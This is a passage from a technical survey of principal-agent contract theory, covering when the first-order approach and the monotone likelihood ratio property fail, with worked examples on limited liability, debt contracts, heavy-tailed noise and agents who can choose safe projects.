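Without MLRP, even the first step fails, because the evidence can rise and then fall. Two later parts of the proof depend on the one-term claim, so they are no longer justified either. One is meant to show that the search for b stops at the right value. The other is meant to show that if the worst alternative keeps moving closer to the intended action, the first-order approach is valid there.

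The earlier example with Cauchy noise, an effort cost of a²/4 and an intended action of 3 shows that second part failing. With square-root utility, deterring one deviation adds to the cost of a flat wage the square of the effort cost that the deviation saves, divided by the variance of the likelihood ratio. An agent who falls short by D saves D(6 − D)/4, and the variance is D²/2, so the extra cost is

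(6 − D)²/8.

This is highest as D approaches zero. The sandwich method therefore returns the first-order approach's contract, with an expected wage of 20.5, and the agent responds with no effort.

### Keeping the first-order condition as well

Ke's earlier paper keeps the first-order condition and adds one no-jump constraint to it. For a single task and a risk-neutral principal, the contract becomes

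1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y) + δ[1 − f(y|â)/f(y|a)].

The paper claims that the optimal contract for any action the principal can induce has this form, regardless of whether the first-order approach is valid or MLRP holds. It extends the claim to several tasks and signals, and uses it to rank information systems.

The claim is true if the first-order approach is valid, because δ can then be zero. The Cauchy example tests the claim in a case where that approach fails and effort cannot be negative.

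| Constraints besides participation | Expected wage | Agent's utility from no effort |
|---|---|---|
| First-order condition | 20.5 | 2.62 |
| First-order condition, no jump to 0.42 | 20.698 | 1.758 |
| First-order condition, no jump to 0 or 0.67 | 20.700 | 1.75 |

The second row is the contract that Ke's method selects, because 0.42 is the most expensive alternative to deter once the first-order condition holds. Under this contract, the agent gets 1.75 from the intended effort, which is less than he gets from doing nothing. The third contract leaves him no profitable deviation, and both of its no-jump multipliers are positive, so it is the cheapest such contract and does not have the form that Ke claims. The claim also fails under MLRP. In the exponential example with a continuous range of effort, the first-order condition and the worst single no-jump constraint give an expected wage of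 1.7469, slightly below the true value of 1.7471.

The proof goes wrong when it generalizes from one change in the contract to all changes. Ke alters the optimal contract in a given direction, raising pay at some outputs, and finds multipliers that balance the principal's costs and benefits for that change. The wage formula requires the same multipliers to work for every direction, which Ke assumes without proof.

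Ke and Ryan try to solve the same problem in their paper on monotone contracts. They argue that if the one-term formula failed, one could construct a second change in the contract that matches the first on three weighted averages but makes a fourth positive, which would be a contradiction. But the fourth average is a combination of the other three and is zero for any change that matches them, so the construction is impossible whether or not the formula holds.

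### Does pay rise with output?

The monotonicity theorem in that paper uses the one-term formula and assumes a binding participation constraint and at least one alternative best response. If the only no-jump term involves a lower action, MLRP makes that term rise with output, and the wage rises with it. The argument therefore uses MLRP twice, first to reduce the contract to one term and then to show that the term rises with output. Without MLRP, a one-term contract can still have a hump, as two-action contracts under Cauchy noise do.

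The earlier example with four outputs cast doubt on this theorem, and a simpler example with continuous output contradicts it. Let output y lie between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to exp(ay), where the action a can be −1, 0 or 1. MLRP holds because the score rises one for one with output. The three actions cost the agent 0, 0.1 and 0.19, respectively, and the agent has square-root utility and a reservation utility of 1. The principal wants the middle action, which makes all outputs equally likely. The cheapest contract that implements it leaves the agent indifferent among all three actions. The wage rises from about 0.04 at an output of 0 to 2.06 at an output of 0.82, then falls to 1.90 at an output of 1. The fall deters the agent from choosing the highest action. If the cost of effort is defined as in the exponential example, the agent can be allowed to choose any action between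 −1 and 1, and the contract stays the same.

A weaker result holds. If only lower actions have positive multipliers, then under MLRP every no-jump term rises with output, so the wage never falls as output increases, however many such terms there are.

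## Which cases without the property have been solved completely?

Economists have solved two kinds of problem without assuming the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP). In one kind, effort only shifts probability between two fixed distributions of output. In the other, both parties are risk neutral and the wage cannot be negative. The solution to this second kind is usually simple only if the agent has just two possible actions or the contract is restricted in some way.

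### Effort that shifts weight between two distributions

Suppose output comes from a good distribution with density g or a poor one with density h, and effort raises the chance p(a) that it comes from the good one:

f(y|a) = p(a) g(y) + (1 − p(a)) h(y).

Grossman and Hart named this the spanning condition. In one of Kirkegaard's examples, a parts supplier divides the working day between an advanced new technology and an old one that is less reliable but easier to use. The densities g and h can have any shape, including shapes with heavy tails or several humps.

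As noted earlier, sorting outputs by r(y) = g(y)/h(y) restores MLRP in this case. The reason is that the likelihood ratio between a higher action a_H and a lower action a_L,

[1 + p(a_H)(r − 1)] / [1 + p(a_L)(r − 1)],

rises with r whenever p(a_H) exceeds p(a_L). The first-order approach can still fail, because p may rise slowly at first and then quickly.

Kirkegaard (2017), in *Moral hazard and the spanning condition without the first-order approach*, solves the problem completely. It helps to measure effort by its cost, so that c(a) = a. The agent's expected utility is then

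U(a) = ∫ v(y) h(y) dy + p(a) D − a, where D = ∫ v(y) [g(y) − h(y)] dy.

The contract affects incentives only through D, the extra utility that the agent expects when output comes from the good distribution. For U to be flat at the intended action a₀, D must equal 1/p′(a₀). Substituting this value gives

U(a₀) − U(a) = [p(a₀) + (a − a₀) p′(a₀) − p(a)] / p′(a₀).

The contract no longer appears in the expression. The bracket is the height of the tangent to p at a₀ above the curve at a. If the tangent is on or above the curve everywhere, every contract that makes the agent's utility flat at a₀ also deters all distant deviations. If the tangent is below the curve anywhere, no contract can induce a₀.

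To solve the problem, the principal first finds the actions that pass the tangent test and adds the lowest and highest actions, which some contract can always induce. The principal then applies the first-order approach to this restricted set. At interior actions the wage follows the short formula, 1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y), with no terms for distant deviations. At each end of the range, one incentive constraint is enough. To induce the lowest action, for example, the principal only has to make it as attractive as the nearest action that passes the test. If there is no gap between the two, the principal only has to ensure that the agent's utility does not rise with effort at the lowest action.

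If p is concave in the cost of effort, every action passes and the ordinary first-order approach is valid, whatever the shapes of g, h and the wage. The approach therefore remains valid with a wage floor, which undermines Jewitt's conditions, as long as the agent's utility from pay has no upper limit.

### An example with a gap

One of Kirkegaard's examples has a good outcome worth 9.4 and a bad one worth 5. The chance of the good outcome is

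p(a) = a + (a² − a³)/2,

for efforts between 0 and 2/3. This function is convex below 1/3 and concave above. The agent has square-root utility and a reservation utility of 2.

MLRP holds automatically with two outcomes, but a small change can make it fail without affecting the solution. Suppose the bad outcome, originally 5, becomes an even gamble between 0 and 10, which has the same average. Careful work always produces 9.4, so an output of 10 is evidence of neglect. An output of 0 is equally strong evidence, so both earn the same wage.

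The table shows the contracts that the first-order approach gives for several intended efforts. The agent's utility from the intended effort is 2 in each row.

| Intended effort | Wage for 0 or 10 | Wage for 9.4 | Predicted profit | Agent's utility from no effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 0.464 | 4.03 | 8.31 | 1.033 | 2.007 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8.35 | 1.031 | 2 |
| 0.667 | 3.71 | 8.56 | 0.956 | 1.926 |

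The best contract induces an effort of 0.5 and pays 8.35 for an output of 9.4 but only 4 for an output of 10. Predicted profit is highest at an effort of 0.464, but an agent offered the contract designed to induce it would exert no effort, leaving the principal with 0.97. No contract can induce an effort strictly between 0 and 0.5, because in that range the last bit of effort raises the chance of success by more than the average bit does. A bonus just large enough to justify the last bit is therefore too small to compensate the agent for the whole effort. Above 0.5, the last bit raises the chance of success by less than the average bit does.

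The same method explains Mirrlees's counterexample, in which the principal's best action was about 0.957. Kirkegaard treats z as a bonus, exp(−(a + 1)²) as the chance of receiving it and −exp(−(a − 1)²) as the cost of effort. Different actions can have the same cost, so he splits the problem into one with positive bonuses and one with negative bonuses. No contract can induce an action strictly between −0.957 and 0.957. The optimum lies at the edge of this gap, where profit is still rising toward the actions inside it, so the ordinary first-order conditions do not identify it.

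Any problem with two outputs satisfies the spanning condition, including the one for which Araujo and Moreira solved 20 systems of nonlinear equations. Kirkegaard points out that one of LiCalzi and Spaeter's two families also satisfies it, because its distribution functions have the form y + β(y)γ(a). LiCalzi and Spaeter restricted β and γ so that Rogerson's conditions would hold, but the two-step method does not need those restrictions.

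Additive noise with a density on the whole real line never satisfies the spanning condition when effort is continuous. That condition requires f_aa to be the same multiple of f_a at every output. With additive noise, the slope of the noise density would then have to be an exponential function, and no density on the whole line has such a slope, so the solution does not cover the Student-t or Cauchy examples.

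### Adding a third distribution

With three distributions, incentives depend on two numbers instead of one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the weights on densities g₁ and g₂, with the remaining weight on h, and let D₁ and D₂ be the extra utility that the agent expects from g₁ and g₂ compared with h. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the heights of the tangents at a₀ above the curves p₁ and p₂. If the agent's utility is flat at a₀, deviating to a costs him

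T₁(a) D₁ + T₂(a) D₂.

If p₁ is strictly concave, T₁ is positive at every other action, so the condition for deterring a deviation becomes

D₁ + D₂ T₂(a)/T₁(a) ≥ 0.

Kirkegaard observes that the principal need only check the two deviations at which T₂/T₁ is smallest and largest. These deviations depend only on how effort changes the weights, so the principal can find them before choosing a contract. If p₂″/p₁″ also moves in only one direction as effort rises, the two deviations are the lowest and highest actions.

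In that case, the two constraints cannot both bind, because D₁ and D₂ would then both be zero and the agent would have no reason to work. The wage formula therefore needs at most one no-jump term besides the score, so Ke's one-term formula is correct here, although it fails in general.

Any problem with three outputs has this form. In the earlier example where a small violation of MLRP made the first-order approach fail, T₂/T₁ is −1 at every deviation, so the distant constraints required only that the contract pay at least as much for output 3 as for output 2.

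### Risk-neutral agents with limited liability

When a risk-neutral agent chooses between two actions and cannot be paid a negative wage, the principal pays only at the output with the highest likelihood ratio, as in Diamond's analysis. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) prove this for any number of outputs, with or without MLRP, in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*.

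Without MLRP, the output that best distinguishes effort from no effort may be a middling one. In the earlier Cauchy example, it is 3.30 for an effort of 3. Output is continuous there, so the principal can always lower the expected wage by paying a larger sum in a narrower window around 3.30. The expected wage approaches 1.10 times the cost of effort but never reaches it, so no best contract exists. A ceiling on the wage restores a best contract, which pays the ceiling wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff. Those outputs lie within a window under Cauchy noise and above a threshold under normal noise.

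With more than two actions, the principal can still pay at a single output if that output has the highest likelihood ratio against every action that takes less effort. Paying there deters each of those actions more per dollar than paying at any other output. The contract must also avoid tempting the agent into an action that takes more effort. The likelihood ratio condition is much weaker than MLRP because the comparisons only have to share the same top output, not the same ranking of all outputs. Under MLRP, the top output in every comparison is the highest output, and Balmaceda and colleagues show that an optimal contract pays only for that output if total surplus (expected output minus the cost of effort) never falls as effort rises.

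Pay spreads to several outputs when no single output is the best evidence against every binding deviation. In the earlier example with a shortcut, output 2 is the best evidence against low effort and output 3 is the best evidence against the shortcut. If the shortcut costs the agent 0.7, the principal must pay a risk-neutral agent 4 for output 2 and 3 for output 3. The expected cost is 3, twice what it would be without the shortcut.

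With finitely many actions and outputs, finding the cheapest contract is a linear program. If the participation constraint does not bind, there is a cheapest contract that pays the agent for no more output levels than there are binding incentive constraints.

### When both parties' shares must rise

Innes required that neither the wage, w(y), nor the principal's share, y − w(y), fall as output rises, which keeps the slope of the wage between 0 and 1. If the principal's share could fall, the agent could secretly borrow money to inflate output and collect the higher wage, or the principal could gain by sabotaging the project.

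Innes proved that under MLRP, with both parties risk neutral, the best contract is debt:

w(y) = max(y − R, 0).

The agent is an entrepreneur who owes an investor an amount R, repays as much of it as output allows and keeps the rest. High outputs are the best evidence of effort, so the entrepreneur's pay rises with output as steeply as permitted when output is high and doesn't rise at all when output is lower.

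Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, replace MLRP with a weaker condition. If the principal makes the wage slightly steeper at output y, the agent earns more at every output above y. The cost is proportional to the probability of exceeding y, which is 1 − F(y|a). The agent's marginal return to effort rises in proportion to −F_a(y|a), the rate at which effort increases that probability. The ratio of benefit to cost is the critical ratio:

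ρ(y,a) = −F_a(y|a) / [1 − F(y|a)].

If output is a function Y(θ, a) of luck θ and effort a, this equals the hazard rate of luck times Y_a/Y_θ. The hazard rate is the density of luck at θ divided by the probability that luck exceeds θ. The ratio Y_a/Y_θ is the amount of luck that one unit of effort can replace.

The critical ratio is also the rate at which the logarithm of 1 − F(y|a) rises with effort, so the ratio rises with output exactly when more effort lowers the hazard rate of output, f(y|a)/[1 − F(y|a)]. This means that if output reaches a given level, it is less likely to stop there when the agent has worked harder.

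The critical ratio at y is the average score of all outputs above y, so it rises wherever the score at y is below that average. MLRP guarantees this everywhere but is not required, because the average can keep rising even if the score falls over some range of outputs.

The expected wage and the marginal return to effort are both weighted sums of the wage's slope at different outputs:

expected wage = w(0) + ∫ w′(y) [1 − F(y|a)] dy,

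marginal return = ∫ w′(y) [−F_a(y|a)] dy.

Here the lowest output is zero. To provide a given marginal return at the lowest cost, the principal sets the slope to 1 where the critical ratio is highest and to 0 elsewhere. If the ratio rises with output, the slope is 1 above some cutoff, and the contract is debt. If it falls, the slope is 1 below some cutoff, and the contract is a capped bonus, w(y) = min(y, R). If it is constant, all contracts that induce the same effort and pay the same at the lowest output have the same cost, so a fixed share of output is as good as debt.

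### What the proof assumes about effort

The slope calculation covers only small changes in effort, but Poblete and Spulber also deal with large ones. Suppose the ratio rises, and a debt contract gives the agent the same expected utility as another permitted contract at the effort he chooses under that other contract. Debt then has the higher marginal return at that effort. If the ratio rises at every effort level, the same is true at any other effort where the two contracts give equal utility. The two utility curves can therefore cross only once, and debt gives the agent more utility at higher efforts.

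The agent therefore works harder under the debt contract and is at least as well off. The two contracts cost the principal the same at the original effort, and the extra effort raises the amount the principal receives, so debt is better for the principal too.

The proof assumes that output varies smoothly with effort and luck, that it increases with both, and that the lowest output does not depend on effort. It does not need Rogerson's convexity condition or any other guarantee that an effort satisfying the agent's first-order condition is the agent's best choice. It uses the first-order condition only in the constant case, as a necessary condition at an interior effort. The result that some linear contract is optimal in that case also assumes that output is concave in effort.

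Poblete and Spulber state their main result more broadly, for any critical ratio that ranks the states of luck in the same order at every effort. Their proof does not establish this broader result, because a contract sets wages for outputs, and the output that goes with a given state of luck changes with effort. A contract that is steep at the right outputs for one effort may be steep at the wrong ones for another. This problem does not arise if the ratio rises throughout or falls throughout.

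Under additive noise, a unit of effort raises output as much as a unit of luck, so the critical ratio is the hazard rate of the noise at y − a. The hazard rate of log-concave noise never falls. The hazard rate of Cauchy noise with a scale of 1 rises until output is about 0.43 units above effort and then falls, so the theorem supports neither debt nor a capped bonus. Additive noise also requires an adjustment because any lowest output would move with effort. One solution is to assume that revenue cannot fall below zero, so that y = max(0, a + e), where e is the noise, and the same argument then works.

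### Debt when luck is not log-concave

Suppose output is effort times luck, y = aθ. Good and bad times are equally likely, and luck is exponential with mean 1 in bad times and mean 10 in good times. The density of luck is not log-concave, and the hazard rate falls as θ rises. But a unit of effort replaces θ/a units of luck, which rises with θ. The table gives the score and the critical ratio, both multiplied by a.

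| Output divided by effort | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.18 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Critical ratio | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

MLRP fails because the score falls as output rises from about 2.5 to 7 times effort. An output of 7 times effort almost certainly came from good times, and it is below average for good times. The critical ratio still rises throughout, because even higher outputs are strong evidence of effort and raise the average score. The best contract is therefore debt.

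If effort costs 2a² and the reservation utility is zero, the best face value is about 9.2. The agent then chooses an effort of about 0.92 and is just willing to accept the contract, and the principal's expected payoff is 3.37. If the principal instead offers a fixed share of output, the best share is one half, which leads to an effort of 0.69 and an expected payoff of 1.89 for the principal. With observable effort, the principal's expected payoff would be 3.78.

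The theorem stops applying if good times are much better than this. If mean luck in good times is 20 instead of 10, the critical ratio (again multiplied by a) falls from 0.35 when output is twice effort to 0.29 when output is five times effort, then rises again.

### When a capped bonus is best

A critical ratio that falls as output rises is harder to obtain than Poblete and Spulber's discussion suggests. Just above the lowest output, the ratio is the average score over almost all outputs. This average is zero if the range of outputs doesn't depend on effort and no single output has positive probability. If the ratio fell from zero, it would become negative, meaning that effort lowers output. A capped bonus can therefore be best only if the lowest output has positive probability or changes with effort.

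The experiment by Flannery and Roberts fits the case in which the lowest output has positive probability. Effort ruled out the lowest revenue, 12, but did not affect the chance of the highest. If neither party's share may fall as revenue rises, the best contract pays the agent all revenue above 12, up to a maximum payment of 16, so he receives nothing for the lowest revenue and 16 for either of the others. The principal's expected profit is 23, compared with 27 under the best unrestricted contract and 21 if the contract induces no effort.

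### How much surplus can limited liability waste?

The principal may settle for an effort that yields less total surplus to avoid paying the agent a rent above the reservation utility. Balmaceda and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the largest possible surplus by the surplus under the principal's best contract. They prove that the worst possible ratio equals the number of effort levels if MLRP holds and surplus never falls as effort rises.

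In the proof for two effort levels, suppose the principal prefers to induce low effort. The surplus from low effort is then at least the profit from inducing high effort, which equals the surplus from high effort minus the agent's rent. That rent is at most the surplus from low effort, so high effort yields at most twice the surplus of low effort. Each additional effort level can increase the surplus by at most the same amount again.

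The bound is tight. In Balmaceda and colleagues' example, the highest of E effort levels always succeeds, and each step down multiplies the chance of success by a small number ε. Costs are set so that, as ε approaches zero, the surplus from the levels, from lowest to highest, approaches 1, 2, 3 and so on up to E, while the principal's profit approaches 1 at every level. For any positive ε, profit is slightly higher at the lowest level, so the principal chooses it.

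For two effort levels, Balmaceda and colleagues show that the ratio is still at most 2 without MLRP. In the proof, the output with the highest likelihood ratio replaces the highest output.

The bound also holds without MLRP for any number of effort levels, as an argument about linear contracts shows. Assume that outputs are never negative and the agent's outside option is worth zero. Give the agent a share α of output. As α rises from 0 to 1, he moves from the outside option through at most E actions, each with a higher expected output than the last. At α = 1 he chooses the action with the largest surplus, because he receives all of the output. Let Rᵢ and cᵢ be the expected output and cost of the i-th action that he passes through, with R₀ = c₀ = 0 for the outside option. The smallest share that induces the i-th action is

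αᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).

The principal's profit from that action satisfies

(1 − αᵢ) Rᵢ ≥ (1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) = (Rᵢ − cᵢ) − (Rᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ₋₁).

The right side is the increase in surplus from one action to the next. These increases add up to the largest possible surplus, so at least one of the profits is at least 1/E of that surplus. The principal's best contract earns at least as much, and total surplus cannot be less than the principal's profit. The argument also does not require surplus to rise with effort, an assumption that Balmaceda and colleagues conjectured was unnecessary.

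If the agent performs several identical and independent tasks, each with two effort levels and two outcomes, the worst ratio is still 2, however many tasks there are. If the minimum wage can exceed the lowest output, the ratio has no upper limit, because the principal may decline to hire an agent whose work would have been worthwhile. *Bounds on the Welfare Loss of Moral Hazard with Limited Liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2014) gives bounds that also depend on the likelihood ratio at the highest output and on the ratio of the highest effort cost to the lowest.

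When effort is continuous, there are infinitely many levels, so the bound guarantees nothing. The loss in a particular problem can still be small. In the example with good and bad times, the debt contract achieves about 89 percent of the largest possible surplus.

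## What is known about heavy-tailed noise and about agents who can choose risk?

The first-order approach gives the right contract in many more cases than Rogerson's and Jewitt's conditions cover, if the agent has a good enough outside option. Heavy-tailed noise is the main known exception. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) also fails when the agent chooses risk as well as effort, but the contracting problem is easier to solve when the principal knows which risky or safe alternative to guard against.

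### Validity at high reservation utility

Rogerson and Jewitt looked for conditions for the first-order approach that would not depend on how much utility the agent must receive. Even in the simplest example, Azevedo and Wolff's case of normal output and logarithmic utility, whether the approach works depends on that utility. It fails when the reservation wage (the sure payment worth as much to the agent as the outside option) is −$1,000, but holds at all the positive reservation wages they plot. As in the earlier example with normal noise and a wage floor, an agent with a poor outside option may do best to give up. A better outside option forces the principal to pay something at lower outputs too, so the agent has more to lose by giving up.

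Their theorem turns this observation into a general result for a fixed intended action a₀. It depends on what happens at the outputs with the lowest scores, which are the strongest evidence of too little effort. Take all outputs with a score of at most q, where q is zero or negative. This set is a safe low-score region if

f_aa(y|a) ≥ 0

at every output in the set and every action available to the agent. In other words, the probability of each of these bad outputs must be convex in effort, so that extra effort reduces it by less and less. For normal noise, f_aa is nonnegative whenever output is at least one standard deviation away from effort. If effort cannot be negative and the standard deviation is $50,000, all outputs below −$50,000 are therefore safe.

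The region also has to be large enough. With logarithmic utility, the theorem compares two numbers. The first, the safe curvature, is an upper bound on how much convexity the outputs outside the region can add to the agent's problem, per unit of score. The second, the safe width, is the distance from the lowest possible score to the top of the region. If

safe curvature / safe width < the smallest value of c″(a),

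the first-order approach is valid at every sufficiently high reservation utility. Normal noise has an infinite safe width because its score has no lower limit, so the ratio is zero and any cost function with c″ bounded above zero will do.

Agents who are more risk averse than this need a different condition. Their utility often has an upper limit, and the principal must be able to create strong enough incentives by withholding pay in the safe region alone. This requires

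(highest possible utility − utility at the wage floor) × safe capacity > c′(a₀),

where the safe capacity is minus the integral of s(y)f(y|a₀) over the region. The condition holds if the agent's initial wealth is low enough. "Sufficiently high" then refers to a range just below the highest reservation utility that any contract with the right local incentives can deliver.

Risk aversion matters because it weakens the agent's response to differences in pay as he gets richer. The theorem's general version requires absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, to be at least a third of absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, which is equivalent to Jewitt's requirement that ω be concave. The theorem also requires absolute risk aversion divided by u′ to grow without limit as wealth rises. Utility with constant absolute risk aversion satisfies both conditions, and so does utility with constant relative risk aversion above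 1. Logarithmic utility, with relative risk aversion of exactly 1, is the borderline case, so it needs the separate comparison of curvature and width. For relative risk aversion below 1, Azevedo and Wolff have an extension that also assumes the expected score is concave in effort. There are simple counterexamples when the agent is risk-neutral.

### How the proof works

The proof shows that the agent's expected utility becomes concave in effort. Let v̄ be the utility that the relaxed contract gives at an output with a score of zero. Since the average score is zero, subtracting v̄ from the agent's utility doesn't change the local incentive condition:

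c′(a₀) = ∫ [v(y) − v̄] s(y) f(y|a₀) dy.

Pay rises with the score, so v(y) − v̄ and s(y) never have opposite signs, and no output contributes a negative amount. If the wage were at its floor for all scores up to some cutoff inside the safe region, those outputs alone would contribute the gap between v̄ and utility at the floor, multiplied by the capacity of that set. Raising the reservation utility raises v̄, and eventually this contribution would exceed c′(a₀). The floor can therefore bind only at scores below the cutoff once the reservation utility is high enough.

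The second step looks at curvature. Since f_aa also integrates to zero,

U″(a) = ∫ [v(y) − v̄] f_aa(y|a) dy − c″(a).

In the safe region, v(y) is at most v̄ and f_aa is never negative, so outputs there cannot make U convex. The convex kink at the wage floor, which undermines Jewitt's argument, now lies in this region.

The last step deals with the remaining outputs, whose contribution depends on how steeply utility rises with the score. Because the floor binds only at very low scores, μ cannot be too large relative to λ, so with enough risk aversion the slope falls toward zero as λ grows. With logarithmic utility, the bound on the slope instead approaches one divided by the distance between two cutoffs in the safe region, which gives rise to the ratio of curvature to width. In both cases c″ eventually outweighs the remaining convexity, so the agent has no profitable deviation, small or large.

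### How high is high enough?

The theorem gives no figure, and Azevedo and Wolff compare it in this respect to the central limit theorem, which is useful only because moderately large samples are usually large enough. They therefore solved 25 specifications numerically, with normal, Poisson, exponential, gamma, geometric, Bernoulli, binomial and Student-t output. They varied the noise, the agent's wealth, the cost of effort and relative risk aversion (from 0.25 to 2). The tasks bring in around $100,000 in revenue.

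The monopsony wage corresponds to the utility the agent would get if the principal could ignore the outside option. Apart from the Student-t cases, the first-order approach fails only when the reservation wage is below the monopsony wage or barely above it. Some of these specifications do not meet the theorem's numerical conditions, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary.

In these runs the principal also chooses the action, which makes the approach look somewhat better. As the outside option improves, the principal tends to ask for less effort, and the approach is trivially valid for the lowest action because a flat wage is enough to induce it. The theorem avoids this trivial case by fixing the action. The numerical results for fixed actions are similar, although the thresholds are often higher.

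The theorem no longer requires MLRP. In slides from March 2026, Azevedo and Wolff assumed that the score rises with output, but the September version ranks outputs only by their scores. The theorem therefore covers noise drawn from a two-humped mixture of two normal distributions. Far below both humps, the score falls without limit and the density is convex in effort.

For this kind of noise, however, the required reservation utility can be implausibly high. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and output is normal with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean 50 above effort in good times and 50 below it in bad times. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The agent has logarithmic utility, an initial wealth of 50 and an effort cost of a²/30,000, and the principal wants an effort of 100. If the agent cuts effort to 40, output in good times is about 90. The principal would mistake this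 for an excellent result in bad times, when an effort of 100 produces about 50. Under the relaxed contract, this deviation raises the agent's utility by about 0.09, as much as a 9 percent increase in wealth would.

Raising the reservation wage from $20,000 to any realistic level hardly changes this. The floor almost never binds, and the principal multiplies the agent's wealth by the same factor at every output. With logarithmic utility, that adds the same amount to utility everywhere and leaves incentives unchanged. The theorem still holds, because falling to the floor becomes a worse and worse punishment as the agent gets richer. But at an effort of 40, the agent is so unlikely to reach the floor that the reservation wage would need quadrillions of digits for the threat to deter him.

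### Student-t noise

Student-t noise usually has no safe region at all. With d degrees of freedom and scale σ, the score is lowest at

y* = a₀ − σ√d,

so every nonempty set of low-score outputs contains y*. The curvature of the density with respect to effort is given by

f_aa(y|a) / f(y|a) = (d + 1)[(d + 2)(y − a)² − dσ²] / [dσ² + (y − a)²]².

A safe region requires this to be nonnegative at y* for every action the agent can choose. If y* is itself an available action, the agent could choose a = y*, and the ratio would then be

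−(d + 1)/(dσ²),

which is negative for all parameter values. The reason is that y* would then be the most likely output, and a smooth density is concave at its peak. The output that is the strongest evidence of slightly too little effort is thus typical of an agent who works much less.

Azevedo and Wolff illustrate the problem with d = 1.15 and σ = 20, again in thousands of dollars. The output y* is then about 21 below the intended action. A safe region could exist only if the agent could not cut effort by more than about 9. The first-order approach often fails in their Student-t examples, including at high reservation wages.

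An empty safe region means only that the theorem is silent. Cauchy noise, the case d = 1, shows when the first-order approach actually fails. Let the scale be 1, let utility be the square root of pay and let effort cost ka²/2, where k is any positive number. If the wage floor does not bind, an agent who falls short of a₀ by x gains

kx² [a₀x/(4 + x²) − 1/2].

This is positive for some feasible x exactly when a₀ is greater than 2. So the first-order approach is valid for intended efforts up to two scale units and fails beyond that. Neither the reservation utility nor k affects the cutoff. Raising the reservation utility adds a constant to the agent's utility from pay, and raising k increases the effort cost and the incentives proportionally.

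Logarithmic utility gives almost the same cutoff. Changing d from 1.15 to 1, while keeping Azevedo and Wolff's cost function, initial wealth and scale of 20, makes an exact solution possible. At an intended action of 100, an agent who does nothing loses only 0.08 in expected utility from pay and saves 0.33 in effort. Both numbers are the same at every positive reservation wage because the floor never binds. The approach fails for intended actions above about 40, which is again twice the scale.

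Very low outputs under Cauchy noise are only weak evidence of shirking, and a better outside option cannot make up for that weakness.

### When the agent can play safe

Heavy tails come from luck that the agent cannot control, but in Chade and Swinkels's *Initiative*, the agent can avoid extreme results by choosing a safer project. The principal wants him to choose the risky project and work hard on it, but sees only the output. On the risky project, effort can take any value in an interval, and higher output is always better evidence of effort. The safe project requires no effort, and its likelihood ratio against the risky one has a single peak at intermediate outputs. MLRP therefore holds among levels of effort on the risky project but fails once the safe project is included.

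If only small changes of effort and the safe project matter, the wage satisfies

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y) − η f_safe(y)/f(y|a₀),

where η is the multiplier on the safe project. The last term is an ordinary no-jump term, with its constant absorbed into λ. What makes this problem tractable is that the principal knows the distant deviation in advance and does not have to search for it.

The paper's example shows how pay changes. Output can be low, middle or high. The safe project always gives the middle output. On the risky project, low, middle and high output have probabilities 3/4, 1/6 and 1/12 with no effort and are equally likely with medium effort, while high effort always gives the high output. Medium effort has a disutility of 1, and high effort has a larger one. The agent's utility from a wage w is √(2w), and the reservation utility is 1. The table gives the cheapest wages that induce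 medium effort when the disutility of high effort is too large for the agent to choose it.

| Can the principal see which project the agent chose? | Low output | Middle output | High output | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.09 | 3.46 | 4.34 | 2.63 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9.57 | 3.42 |

The middle output is good evidence of medium effort rather than none, but the safe project also produces it. If the principal cannot see which project the agent chooses, paying more than 0.50 for the middle output would make the agent choose the safe project. The principal therefore has to attach almost all of the reward to the high output, which exposes the agent to more risk and costs the principal 0.79 more.

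According to the 2026 version of *Initiative*, pay generally tends to be flatter at low outputs and steeper at high ones. Under a concavity condition on the likelihood ratios, the contract pays more than the usual one at both extremes of output and less in the middle. The 2025 draft gives a class of examples with square-root utility in which the agent is paid more for low outputs than for middle ones. The draft does not cover the case where the agent can destroy output, which would rule those contracts out.

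The pattern has exceptions because discouraging the safe project also affects effort. If the safe project's typical outputs are also good evidence of effort, paying less for them weakens the incentive to work. The principal restores that incentive by raising μ, and may punish very low outputs more harshly than before. In an example with exponentially distributed output, discouraging the safe project instead encourages effort, so μ falls and the principal pays less for the very highest outputs than she would if the project were observable. Under a weaker condition on the likelihood ratios, the two wage schedules cross at most three times, so the pattern can fail only in these ways.

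### Go big or go home

The principal may also change how much effort to ask for. Suppose high effort costs the agent 3.4 in the small example, and the low and middle outputs are worth 0 and 1 to the principal. A principal who can see the project chooses medium effort whether the high output is worth 9 or 10.8. A principal who cannot see it gives up on initiative and accepts the safe project at 9, but asks for high effort at 10.8. High effort never produces the ambiguous middle output, so ruling out the safe project does not make high effort more expensive to induce.

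*Initiative* proves a general version of this result, "go big or go home", assuming that the extra cost of discouraging the safe project has a single peak as intended effort rises. When the value of effort to the principal is above a cutoff, the principal asks for at least as much effort as if the project were observable; below the cutoff, the principal asks for at most that much or settles for the safe project. The single peak appears consistently in the paper's examples, but the paper has no simple assumptions about noise and effort costs that guarantee it.

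The results also rely on the first-order approach for effort, which the classic conditions do not justify here because the wage may fall with output. The approach is valid when every output's probability is linear in effort. It can also be valid when stakes are high, meaning that both the agent's outside option and his value to the principal are large. Swinkels and Chade (2020), in *The Moral Hazard Problem with High Stakes*, showed that the principal's cost of inducing effort then takes a simple limiting form and is convex in the action. *Initiative* extends this to the contract, which approaches the square-root solution when measured in utility. If that solution deters all deviations in effort, with some strictness near the intended action, so does the true contract at high enough stakes. This result excludes logarithmic utility and greater risk aversion, which Azevedo and Wolff's theorem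 covers.

### Money managers

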